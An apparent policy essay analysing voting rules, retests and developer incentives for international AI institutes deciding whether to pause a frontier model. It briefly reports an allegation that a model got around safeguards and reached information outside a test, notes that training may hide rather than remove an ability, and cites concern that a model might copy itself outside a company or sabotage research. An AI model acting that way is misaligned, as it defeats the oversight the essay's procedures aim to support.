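Institutes can have reasons to misreport even when their governments all want the right decision. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that voters who share a goal may do better by voting against their own information when everyone else votes honestly. Universal honest voting is therefore not a Nash equilibrium in their model.

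An institute's report matters only when it changes the outcome. Under the majority rule with three institutes, that happens only when the other two disagree, so exactly one of their findings is adverse. An adverse result from the deciding institute brings the total to two, and a clearing result leaves it at one. By the earlier calculation, two adverse findings justify a pause and one does not, as long as a miss is between about 0.55 and 11.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Within that range honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no institute gains by misreporting if the others report honestly. If a miss were 20 times as bad, one adverse finding would be enough to justify a pause, so an institute with a clearing result would have reason to report a crossing anyway.

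Requiring unanimity makes the problem worse. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that a jury that must be unanimous to convict can convict more innocent defendants than one that decides by majority. A juror's vote is decisive only if all the others have voted to convict, which gives a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent a reason to doubt that impression. The same reasoning applies to a rule that pauses a model only if all three institutes report a crossing. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an institute with a clearing result would, in equilibrium, report a crossing about 45% of the time. The rule's false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1% to 13%, and its detection rate from 34% to 58%. The total loss would fall because the benefit of catching more crossings would outweigh the harm from more false alarms, but many reports of a crossing would contradict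 the institute's own result.

None of the four rules requires unanimity for a pause, but the strictest-finding rule requires it for a release. Under that rule, an institute may be tempted to withhold an adverse result, because the result changes the outcome only when every other institute has found no crossing, which suggests a false alarm. The same reasoning applies in the unilateralist's curse. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, an institute would suppress about a quarter of its adverse results, and the rule would detect 90% of models that have crossed the threshold instead of 97%.

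People vote somewhat strategically in experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* describes a laboratory test with groups of three or six. When conviction required unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own information suggested innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions matched these individual votes better than they matched the groups' decisions.

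The theory assumes that voters can learn about each other's evidence only by guessing what it must be if their own vote is decisive. It also assumes that they know the error rates, agree on how bad a miss is, and care only about the decision. Institutes that exchange logs before voting do not have to guess. An institute that reports a crossing must also show a successful attack, so it cannot report one it never achieved, and it can hide an adverse result only by leaving runs out of its records. Strategic voting of this kind is therefore mostly a danger when institutes submit only a yes or no. Publishing records does less to ensure that an institute tries hard, because a team that would rather not find anything can run a weak test and record it completely and truthfully.

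### Austria and genetically modified maize

A long European dispute shows how countries can maintain safety objections despite expert advice against them. In 1998 the European authorities approved MON810, a genetically modified maize from the American company Monsanto. Austria banned it provisionally in June 1999, under a clause that let a country act on new evidence of risk. To end such a ban, the European Commission had to put a proposal to the Council, where national ministers cast weighted votes. The Council could reject the proposal by a qualified majority, which was well over half of those votes. If there was no qualified majority for or against, the Commission could adopt the proposal.

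The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the provisional prohibition* (2009) sets out most of this history. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave the scientific opinions.

| Date | Body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | EFSA | Austria's evidence does not justify a ban |
| June 2005 | Council | Rejects lifting the ban |
| March 2006 | EFSA | No reason to expect harm to health or the environment |
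| December 2006 | Council | Rejects lifting the ban |
| October 2007 | Council | No qualified majority on lifting the ban on import and processing |
| December 2008 | EFSA | Austria's new evidence does not justify a ban on growing the maize |
| March 2009 | Council | Rejects lifting the ban on growing the maize |

In the last vote, 22 countries with 282 of the 345 votes sided with Austria, according to the French Ministry of Ecology's *Jean-Louis BORLOO et Chantal JOUANNO se félicitent de la décision du Conseil* (2009). DW's *Food Fight* (2009) names only Britain, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden as supporters of the Commission. In a case brought by the United States, a WTO panel had already concluded that the European countries' safeguard bans were not based on proper risk assessments (WTO, 2006).

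The ministers argued on scientific grounds that the national bans rested on a more rigorous assessment than the original approval, and that the assessment should take account of regional farming and ecology. EFSA examined Austria's evidence on that last point and was not persuaded. The ministers also appealed to public opinion and to countries' right to decide for themselves. Several had a direct interest, too. The French ministry said it was pleased that the vote strengthened France's own ban on the same maize. The Irish minister told the Oireachtas (2009), Ireland's parliament, that he had strongly supported Austria and Hungary, and he was committed to making the whole island free of genetically modified crops.

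Since 2015, European Union governments have no longer had to present every objection to growing genetically modified crops as a safety finding. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) lets countries ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or socioeconomic effects, without reopening the safety assessment. Its preamble acknowledges that national concerns had not been only about safety. Agence Europe's *Nineteen countries aim to ban EU-authorised GMOs* (2015) reports that within months, 19 of the 28 member states had asked to opt out for some or all of their territory.

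An agreement on AI could copy this by letting a government keep a model out of its own market for stated economic or political reasons, without claiming that the model has crossed a threshold. Governments would then have less need to misuse findings that bind everyone else. This option would not help a government that wants to stop the model worldwide. The dispute also shows how much the default matters. Austria had to give up its ban on import and processing in May 2008 because the ministers were deadlocked, which left the decision to the Commission even though the ministers had not come round to EFSA's view.

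### Washington and Beijing

No agreement requires American and Chinese institutes to evaluate each other's models, but the reaction to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, suggests how either side would receive an adverse finding from the other. In July 2026 Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models and that Kimi K3 had revived the effort. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the effort to fear of losing a technological monopoly.

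The joint British and American assessment, which came days later, gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). This result did not help those who wanted to ban the model as a cyber threat, so the American institute does not seem to have exaggerated the danger to suit them. A suspicious Chinese reader could still find a motive, because a low score makes American models look better. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind is open to the same suspicion. A government can gain from calling a rival's model either dangerous or weak, and it is hard to know in advance which it will prefer.

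American politicians have mixed safety with commerce more openly. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by House chairmen that compares Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. One finding concerns the lack of an American open-weight competitor at the right price, and the first set of recommendations is about building one. Another finding is that the Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in "ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and the report has a classified annex. The concern may be justified, but no retest could refute it. An agreement should not accept it as an adverse finding unless an institute can turn it into a result that others can check.

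Publishing findings hastily would add to the distrust. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the American think tank CNAS, summarises a proposal that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Three days is enough to run some tests, but hardly enough to rule out scoring errors or cheating. According to the Chinese introduction, the report's various "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China.

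Chinese state media treat private research with the same suspicion. In August Reuters reported an American security firm's allegation that Kimi K3 could get around safeguards and reach information outside the limits of a test. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) cites the story as part of a campaign to associate Chinese models with danger. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's response when American agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", training their models on the outputs of American ones. The ministry called the charge groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext. A pause based on an American finding could well get the same response, although the distillation dispute was not about dangerous abilities.

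### Making false findings harder to sustain

Open records are the most useful remedy against false adverse findings, but rivals are the least likely to show each other how an attack works. The accusing institute could instead demonstrate the attack to a referee, on a target the doubting government chooses, without revealing the method. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses a related suggestion from the researcher Luca Righetti, which is to start with the result that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt and design a test that could produce it.

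Findings about Chinese models are also easier to check than findings about American ones. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, any institute can rerun an American test of it. The best American models run on company servers, so a Chinese institute would need the developer's help to test them or to verify an American finding that they are below the threshold. If the United States wanted its adverse findings on Chinese models to bind China, China could reasonably ask for access to American models in return.

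A retest by a third country would suit both sides better than a retest by either. Chinese experts seem open to something like it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by a Chinese-led group with Western contributors, proposes starting with joint evaluations and keeping third-party verification records, and only later exploring whether countries could recognise each other's results. The shortage of capable testers is a serious obstacle. According to the report, fewer than 40% of 24 countries (nine at most) have relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. The two rivals could agree on a list of acceptable testers before any dispute and draw one by lot when a dispute arises, which would leave less time to put pressure on the chosen tester.

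Recusal, in which an institute with a stake in the result gives up its vote, can leave the effect of its bias in place. If A steps aside in the three-institute example and a tie means no pause, a pause requires both B and C to report a crossing, just as it would if A had voted to clear the model. If A and B both step aside, C decides alone, as it would if they had voted and their opposite biases had cancelled out. If A was honest, recusal also removes a useful vote. Most disputes involve American or Chinese models, so recusal would regularly exclude two of the countries best able to test them. An institute that steps aside should still submit its evidence.

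Symmetrical exposure means that the standard a government applies to foreign models also applies to its own. Suppose two rivals each gain *g* when a false finding holds up the other's model and lose *l*, a larger amount, when one holds up their own. Under the strictest-finding rule each gains from a false finding whatever the other does, so both file one and both end up worse off by *l* − *g*. If they expect to meet again over later models, and one false finding would end all restraint, each does better to stay honest when

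$$\delta \geq \frac{g}{l}$$

where δ is the weight a government gives to the next model relative to the present one. With *g* at 1 and *l* at 3, δ has to be at least a third. A government that believes the present model will decide the race has a δ near zero, and nothing in this arrangement would restrain it. Exposure is also uneven. CNAS puts Chinese models three to twelve months behind American ones, so a strict reading of a threshold would stop American models first. For a rival three months behind, even a one-month pause on the leader's model would close a third of the gap.

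A penalty for findings that fail a retest would have to account for how often honest institutes' findings fail. With the error rates and quality test used here, 44% of an honest institute's adverse findings would fail, mainly because most models have not crossed the threshold. For an institute that always reports a crossing, the figure is 66%. Governments relying on failure rates alone would need about 40 retested findings to have a 90% chance of catching the biased institute and a 5% chance of wrongly condemning the honest one. Collecting that many could take years, and fining each failure in the meantime would discourage honest institutes from reporting adverse findings.

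It would be better to penalise what an honest institute can avoid, such as altered logs, missing runs or a refusal to allow a retest. An institute could lose, for a fixed period, its power to trigger a pause alone. Governments should also compare how often each institute reports crossings for domestic and for foreign models. An honest institute with these error rates would report a crossing for about 16% of models, so five such findings in a row against one rival would call for an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, since a company's successive models tend to have similar abilities.

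## What each rule encourages developers to do

A developer earns nothing from a new model during a pause, which here means a halt to release. The developer also often decides which institutes see the model, what they see and when, and each of the four rules gives it different reasons to use that control.

### How many institutes to let in

The table shows the chance of a pause when access is voluntary and the developer admits one, two or all three of the recognised institutes, with the error rates used so far. In the majority row, only institutes that report a finding count, and a tie means no pause. In the home-country row, the home institute is always among those admitted.

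| Rule | Not crossed: one / two / three institutes | Crossed: one / two / three institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | 0.10 / 0.19 / 0.271 | 0.70 / 0.91 / 0.973 |
| Majority | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.028 | 0.70 / 0.49 / 0.784 |
| Home country | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Single credible finding | 0.03 / 0.059 / 0.087 | 0.63 / 0.863 / 0.949 |

Under the strictest-finding rule, each extra institute makes a pause more likely, even for a model below the threshold. Under the majority rule, going from one institute to three cuts the risk of a pause for a model below the threshold from 10% to 2.8%. If the model has crossed the threshold, going from one to three makes a pause more likely under both rules. A developer rarely knows for certain whether its model has crossed, but under the majority rule it should expect a lower risk of a pause with three institutes than with one if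 it thinks the chance of a crossing is below about 46%.

Developers can exploit the majority rule, though, by limiting how many institutes test the model. Two institutes is the best number for the developer in either case, because a pause then requires adverse findings from both. If silent institutes count in the total, as in the original definition, a developer that admits only one of three makes a pause impossible. The majority rule therefore encourages wide testing only if the agreement sets a minimum number of testers, preferably an odd number.

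The strictest-finding rule can strongly discourage a developer from adding a third institute. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has crossed the threshold, a third institute raises the chance of a pause by 7.9 percentage points. If a pause would cost $100 million, the free expertise and reputation the developer gains from the third institute must be worth at least $7.9 million. Under the single-credible-finding rule, with its invented quality test, that figure falls to $3.4 million.

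A strict rule can therefore reduce testing when access is voluntary. If developers admitted one institute under the strictest-finding rule and three under the majority rule, the strictest-finding rule would detect 70% of models that had crossed the threshold and the majority rule 78%. The strictest-finding rule would also raise more than three times as many false alarms. Under any of the rules, a developer that admits no institutes faces no pause, so it needs some other reason to cooperate, such as a law or pressure from customers.

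Compulsory access would restore the strictest-finding rule's 97% detection rate, along with its 27% false-alarm rate. But it would fix only the number of institutes that test the model, and a developer could still give them little time or a version that refuses dangerous requests. Poor access would weaken the majority rule most, as weak elicitation did in the earlier calculation. A treaty that made access compulsory would also have to specify the quality of that access.

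Governments could get a similar effect by counting a refusal of access as an adverse finding. However, a developer might then have to choose between pausing and handing its model to an institute with poor security.

### Who gets access today

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the best public comparison of outside testing. The nonprofit graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Four of them described outside tests of their leading models before release.

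| Developer and model | Government institutes named | Fullest access | Longest continuous access | Tests finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK | Pre-release versions, in some tests with the model's full reasoning | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US, UK | No filters or training to refuse | Two to three weeks | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
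| Meta, Muse Spark | None | No filters or training to refuse | Not stated | Yes |

Google DeepMind and Meta named only private testers, although Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement with the American institute in May. The Chinese company Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests. The index found no public account of outside tests for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

Developers attached conditions even to generous access. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers get, but still capped their usage. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results obtained before release, though they can test the public model afterwards and publish those results freely. OpenAI also says that some findings by the American and British institutes stay internal because the institutes prefer it. A second institute might therefore need permission to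 see one of these findings before checking it.

Access can also shrink from one model to the next. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind had given a tester three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Z.ai had reported tests by a Chinese state academy, with freedom to publish and no usage limits. xAI had reported giving unnamed testers more than five weeks of access, but it did not answer the 2026 survey, so its tests may have continued unreported.

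The companies made these arrangements when no rule required them to pause after an adverse finding. Developers might well give less access under a strict pause rule.

The law does little to guarantee access to models. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or reasonable efforts fail to find an evaluator. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028, but these check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. As the index describes them, none of these rules entitles a foreign institute to test a model.

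The terms of the US government's tests are not public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed its voluntary framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

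### Choosing a lenient institute

A developer that can choose its testers may prefer a lenient one. Economists call this forum shopping. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes it as a game with three stages. First, the owner of an idea picks a certifier, knowing that some care more about owners' interests and others more about quality. The certifier then studies the idea and endorses it, rejects it or asks for changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the idea, but its endorsement persuades more users.

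In this model, owners of more attractive ideas pick friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found this pattern among real standard-setting bodies, where those friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions and attracted better standards. For AI, this suggests that the developers of the most capable models, which customers want anyway, have the most reason to choose a lenient institute.

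In Lerner and Tirole's model, the market restrains owners because their users would suffer from poor quality and so discount a soft certifier's approval. The market would probably restrain AI developers less. A company that buys an AI model to write software bears little of the harm if someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that a strict institute has approved.

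Shopping for a favourable result can produce bias even when every tester is honest. If each credit rating agency gives an unbiased forecast but a bond's issuer can choose which one to publish, the published forecast will tend to be too favourable. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that such shopping became a problem when assets grew more complex. Agencies are likely to agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by comparing their forecasts, but honest agencies can disagree more about a complex one.

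For AI, the arithmetic of the drifting threshold applies in reverse. If three institutes make independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of their readings will be about 2.5 points too low on average. If a developer could pick the lowest reading, a model with a true score of 82.5 would appear to score about 80 on average. Better agreement on methods narrows the spread of readings, so developers gain less by shopping for the lowest one.

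A developer can pick the lowest reading only if it can hide the others. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) finds conditions under which sellers first try a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then try a less demanding one if rejected. If a developer could approach all three institutes in private and use any finding that cleared its model, a model that had crossed the threshold would pass 66% of the time. Institutes can prevent this by entering each test in a shared register on the day it starts, so a developer cannot secretly withdraw a model after a bad result.

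Evidence from credit markets suggests that competition between testers can be as harmful as shopping. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied collateralized debt obligations, which pool debts and sell them in slices. Top-rated slices with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping were the only problem, they should have defaulted less often, because a second good rating should be reassuring. The agencies had also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, a practice Griffin and colleagues call catering.

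Reilly and Klerman (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges who want more cases make the law friendlier to plaintiffs, because plaintiffs choose the court. An institute without a legal right of access is under similar pressure if it fears that a developer will withhold its next model after an adverse finding. If several institutes cater to developers, requiring more of them to clear a model will not help much.

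Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025) reports that officials at the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, are worried about ratings shopping in private credit. Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia Business School found that private ratings systematically understate risk. KBRA (2026), a rating agency with an obvious interest in the matter, called the controversy "much ado about nothing".

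American insurance regulators gained the authority to challenge private ratings in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. An AI agreement could similarly let institutes challenge each other's clearing findings. The single-credible-finding rule tests the quality of adverse findings only, but clearing findings are the ones made unreliable when developers shop for a favorable institute.

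There seems to be no public case of an AI developer choosing an institute because it was lenient. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, but the American government's wishes may explain that better than fear of what the institute would find.

### Lobbying the home institute or moving away

Under the home-country rule, a developer cannot choose its institute without moving, so it has more reason to influence the one it has. Lobbying one institute also achieves the most under this rule, because that institute decides alone. Suppose there are three institutes, and lobbying leads the developer's home institute to clear half of the models over the threshold that it would otherwise have caught. The detection rate then falls from 70% to 35% under the home-country rule, from 78% to 64% under the majority rule, and from 97% to 94% under the strictest-finding rule.

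Lobbying of this kind need not concern a particular model, since a company could press for a vaguer threshold or a smaller testing budget. American developers already depend on one administration for some releases, as the limits on GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 in June showed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. Neither case shows improper influence, but both companies had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials involved.

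Moving headquarters is much less plausible for an established developer. It would have to move researchers and model weights as well as a registered office, and its government could obstruct the move. The export controls that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June could probably also keep weights in the country.

The gain from moving might also be small. Suppose the home institute reports an adverse finding on 16% of a developer's models and an institute elsewhere on 5%. Over ten models, moving would avoid about one pause. The June halt lasted 19 days, and few companies would relocate to avoid a halt of that length, but a year-long pause might be reason enough to move.

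A company can train a model abroad without moving its staff by renting computing power in another country. This helps the developer only if the rule defines the home country by where training took place. New companies can also choose a lenient country before they have much to move. Drafters could limit both tactics by defining the home country as the place where the people who control the model work, and by settling which country that is before training starts.

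A developer may gain more from threatening to leave a country, or to keep products out of it, than from actually doing so. The British business secretary's worry about losing access to foreign technology suggests that governments take such threats seriously.

### Releasing early or using the model in-house

A developer can also act before the institutes have finished. Suppose three institutes need two, four and six weeks to test a model, and the developer publishes the weights after three. Only the first institute's finding can arrive in time. Under the strictest-finding rule, the chance of stopping a model that has crossed the threshold therefore falls from 97% to 70%. A majority rule that counts all three institutes cannot stop the model, and the home-country rule can stop it only if the home institute is the fastest.

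No later decision can undo the publication of a model's weights. A government can order the developer to stop distributing them, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable 5 from all its users because it ran the model on servers it controlled.

Companies that sell access to their models would lose revenue by publishing the weights, so developers that already publish weights are mainly the ones tempted to publish early. Some of them, such as Moonshot with Kimi K3, publish quickly even when they have no pause to avoid.

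The remedy is a standstill that bars the developer from publishing weights until the institutes have reported or a deadline has passed. It has to apply before any finding, since an order to stop would otherwise come too late. The deadline keeps a slow or hostile institute from blocking the model indefinitely. A hosted release needs less protection because the developer can withdraw it.

A developer can also keep a model in-house. If only release were paused, the developer could still use the model to write code or help develop a successor, so it would lose sales but not its technical lead. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal deployment. It also acknowledged that internal use can itself be dangerous, because a model with strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might succeed if it tried to copy itself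 outside the company or sabotage research.

Extending the pause to internal use would close this gap but would also make a pause more expensive and give developers more reason to avoid testing. Institutes would need access to company logs to check compliance, whereas anyone can see a public release. A more modest rule would require institutes to test a model before most of the company's staff can use it. Meta reported that its outside tests met that standard.

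### Incentives that improve safety

The prospect of a pause can also make developers more careful, because one way to avoid a pause is to keep a model well below the threshold. Suppose again that the threshold is a score of 80 and each institute's error has a standard deviation of 3 points. To keep the chance of a pause below 5% with one institute, a developer needs a true score of about 75.1. With three institutes, it needs about 76.7 under the majority rule and 73.6 under the strictest-finding rule. The strictest-finding rule therefore encourages a margin almost twice as large as the majority rule, provided the developer cannot exclude institutes.

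Developers already do some of this under their own policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds that models reach before the critical levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. Anthropic tried to selectively reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. Institutes would have to check whether such training had reduced an ability or only hidden it, because a little further training can sometimes restore a hidden ability.

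A pause rule encourages earlier safeguards only if safeguards can prevent or shorten the pause. If the rule considers only the model's ability, a developer gains nothing from having protections ready. Current company policies do give credit for protections. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to chemical or biological attacks, so it treated the model as high-risk and added protections before release. Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its lower threshold for chemical or biological weapons and applied the stronger protections anyway.

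Disputes also give developers a reason to open their records. Under the single-credible-finding rule, a developer can defeat a mistaken finding by showing that the tester's software was faulty or that older models can do the same thing. Under the strictest-finding rule, it has to persuade the institute to withdraw the finding. Either way, it would prefer to share only the records that help its case, so an agreement should require any developer that contests a finding to hand over all its relevant test runs, including the unfavourable ones.

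Deeper cooperation is possible. OpenAI gave the British institute prototype safeguards and details of how its monitoring works, which let the institute test those safeguards more rigorously.

### Evasions and countermeasures

| Rule | Likely evasion | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | Admit one institute or none | Compulsory access on stated terms, or counting a refusal as an adverse finding |
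| Majority | Admit too few institutes for a majority, or mainly lenient ones | A minimum number of testers that the developer does not choose, and a shared register of tests |
| Home country | Lobby the home institute, or threaten to move | Power for other institutes to overrule it, and a home country fixed before training |
| Single credible finding | Withhold the access or records that a second team needs to confirm a finding | Guaranteed access for a rerun, and full disclosure by a developer that contests a finding |
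| Any of the four | Publish the weights before the findings arrive | A standstill on publishing weights, with a deadline for the institutes |
| Any of the four, if a pause covers only release | Use the model in-house | Tests before broad internal use, with access to usage logs |

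## Writing a combined procedure: a worked case

A drafter can use different rules at different stages of the decision. One credible adverse finding is a good reason to hold a model back for three weeks, but not for most of a year while other institutes disagree. In a combined procedure, a single finding can start a provisional pause, the institutes then retest the model together under an uninvolved leader, and the process ends with a vote or a deadline. In this section, a pause means a halt to release.

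Most published treaty proposals stop before this point. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty". Under it, institutes would audit every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and governments would pause the development of any model the institutes judged an unacceptable risk. The proposal has no rule for institutes that disagree, and its wording could support either side. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and governments should pause development if the institutes "determine" that it does. If B finds a danger and A and C do not, the three have not jointly been convinced that the risk is acceptable or determined that it is unacceptable. The developer would have to stop under the first phrase but could continue under the second.

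Scholefield and colleagues also expect that institutes will need to recognise each other's results, because some may get deep access only to models developed in their own country. Without a procedure for challenging those results, recognising them would come close to the home-country rule.

### What a retest adds

This example uses the three institutes from the earlier calculation, each with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and again assumes that one model in ten has crossed the threshold. Two or three adverse findings pause the model outright. One adverse finding leads to a provisional pause and an independent retest, which detects 90% of crossed models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The retest rates are also invented, but a retest should be more accurate than a first test because the team starts with a record of how the attack worked.

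Exactly one institute reports an adverse finding for 18.9% of crossed models and 24.3% of uncrossed ones. Adding the cases that the retest confirms to those that two or more institutes flagged gives the overall detection rate *D* and the rate of full false alarms *F*:

$$D = 0.784 + 0.189 \times 0.9 = 0.954 \qquad F = 0.028 + 0.243 \times 0.05 = 0.040$$

A provisional pause does some harm if the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Suppose this harm is 0.1, on a scale where a mistaken full pause is 1, as it might be if a provisional pause lasted three weeks and a full pause thirty. Pausing a crossed model is correct and adds no harm, so provisional pauses add 0.9 × 0.243 × 0.1, or about 0.022, to the expected harm per model. If a miss is *C* times as bad as a mistaken full pause, the total expected harm per model is about 0.058 + 0.0046*C*.

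| Procedure | Misses per 1,000 models | Full false alarms per 1,000 | Cost at C = 5 | Cost at C = 20 | Cost at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 5 | 36 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Single credible finding | 5 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Strictest finding | 3 | 244 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Majority | 22 | 25 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 2.19 |
| Home country | 30 | 90 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 3.09 |

The combined procedure has the lowest expected loss of the five for any *C* between about 2 and 98. Below that range, the majority rule does better because the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of the extra detections. Above it, the strictest-finding rule does better because even a clean retest leaves some risk. The row for the single-credible-finding rule slightly understates its loss, since the calculation treats its quality test as instant and free. In practice, someone has to decide whether the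 model stays on hold during the check, and the provisional pause is one answer.

The retest is strong enough evidence to decide the matter. After one adverse finding and two clearing ones, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 8%. A retest that confirms the adverse finding raises that chance to 61%, and a clean retest lowers it to 0.9%.

However, the procedure would provisionally pause about 238 models in 1,000, and 219 of those would not have crossed the threshold. More testers would mean more pauses, so an agreement with many members should assign a few institutes to each model instead of letting all of them test it.

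A biased institute does less damage under the combined procedure than under the simpler rules. At *C* = 20, the expected loss rises to about 0.30 if one of the three institutes always reports a crossing, compared with 0.35 under the majority rule and 0.90 under the strictest-finding rule. If one always clears, the expected loss also rises to about 0.30, compared with 1.03 and 0.35 under the same two rules. However, an institute that always reported a crossing would trigger a provisional pause for about 74% of models, so a government could still use it to disrupt a rival with repeated three-week pauses.

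### A retest that copies, and a pause that drags on

These gains shrink quickly if the retest is not independent. Suppose that half the time the second team reproduces the first team's adverse result, even when it is wrong, because both use the same faulty tool. Full false alarms then rise from 4% to 16% of models that have not crossed the threshold, and the expected cost at *C* = 20 rises from 0.15 to 0.23. The chance that a model with a confirmed finding has crossed the threshold falls from 61% to 14%. If the second team copied the result more than about 87% of the time, the strictest-finding rule would have a lower expected cost, because it reaches nearly the same decisions without the retest.

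If the team ignores B's records and its detection rate drops from 90% to 50%, the procedure's loss is 0.30 at *C* = 20, about the same as under the strictest-finding rule. The team should therefore start from B's method but run it on software that B did not write.

Delay also raises the expected cost per model, by about 0.022 for each 0.1 added to the cost of a provisional pause. If the pause lasts long enough to cost half as much as a full one, the total at *C* = 20 is 0.24, and the procedure beats both the majority and strictest-finding rules only for *C* between about 7 and 52. If the pause costs about 0.78, or 23 weeks out of thirty, the strictest-finding rule has the lower expected cost at *C* = 20. The procedure's advantage therefore depends partly on the pause having a fixed end date.

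### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Drafters have to decide what happens when the voters are divided, absent or slow. Two arms control treaties settle this in opposite ways for inspections that one country demands on another's territory.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting country nor the country facing inspection takes part in the decision.

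The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) puts the burden on those who want an inspection. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours.

Suppose that in a council of 51, 20 members favour an inspection, 15 oppose it and 16 abstain. Under the test ban rule the request fails because it needs 30 votes in favour. Under the chemical weapons rule the inspection goes ahead because stopping it would take 39 votes. Abstentions therefore help to block the inspection under the first rule and help it to proceed under the second. In a dispute over an AI model, many governments would probably abstain because their institutes had not tested the model or because they did not want to offend anyone.

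The test ban treaty reverses its default once the inspectors have arrived. They send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. If the inspectors later recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two-thirds of the members vote to continue it.

The early stages of an AI pause should probably work the other way, so that a pause is easy to start and hard to prolong. An inspection is most sensitive at the start, when foreigners enter the country, whereas delaying a release does little harm in the first few days and more with each further week. The treaty's rule on ending an inspection is worth copying unchanged, because it lets the people who have seen the evidence close the case unless a government that disagrees can find the votes to keep it open.

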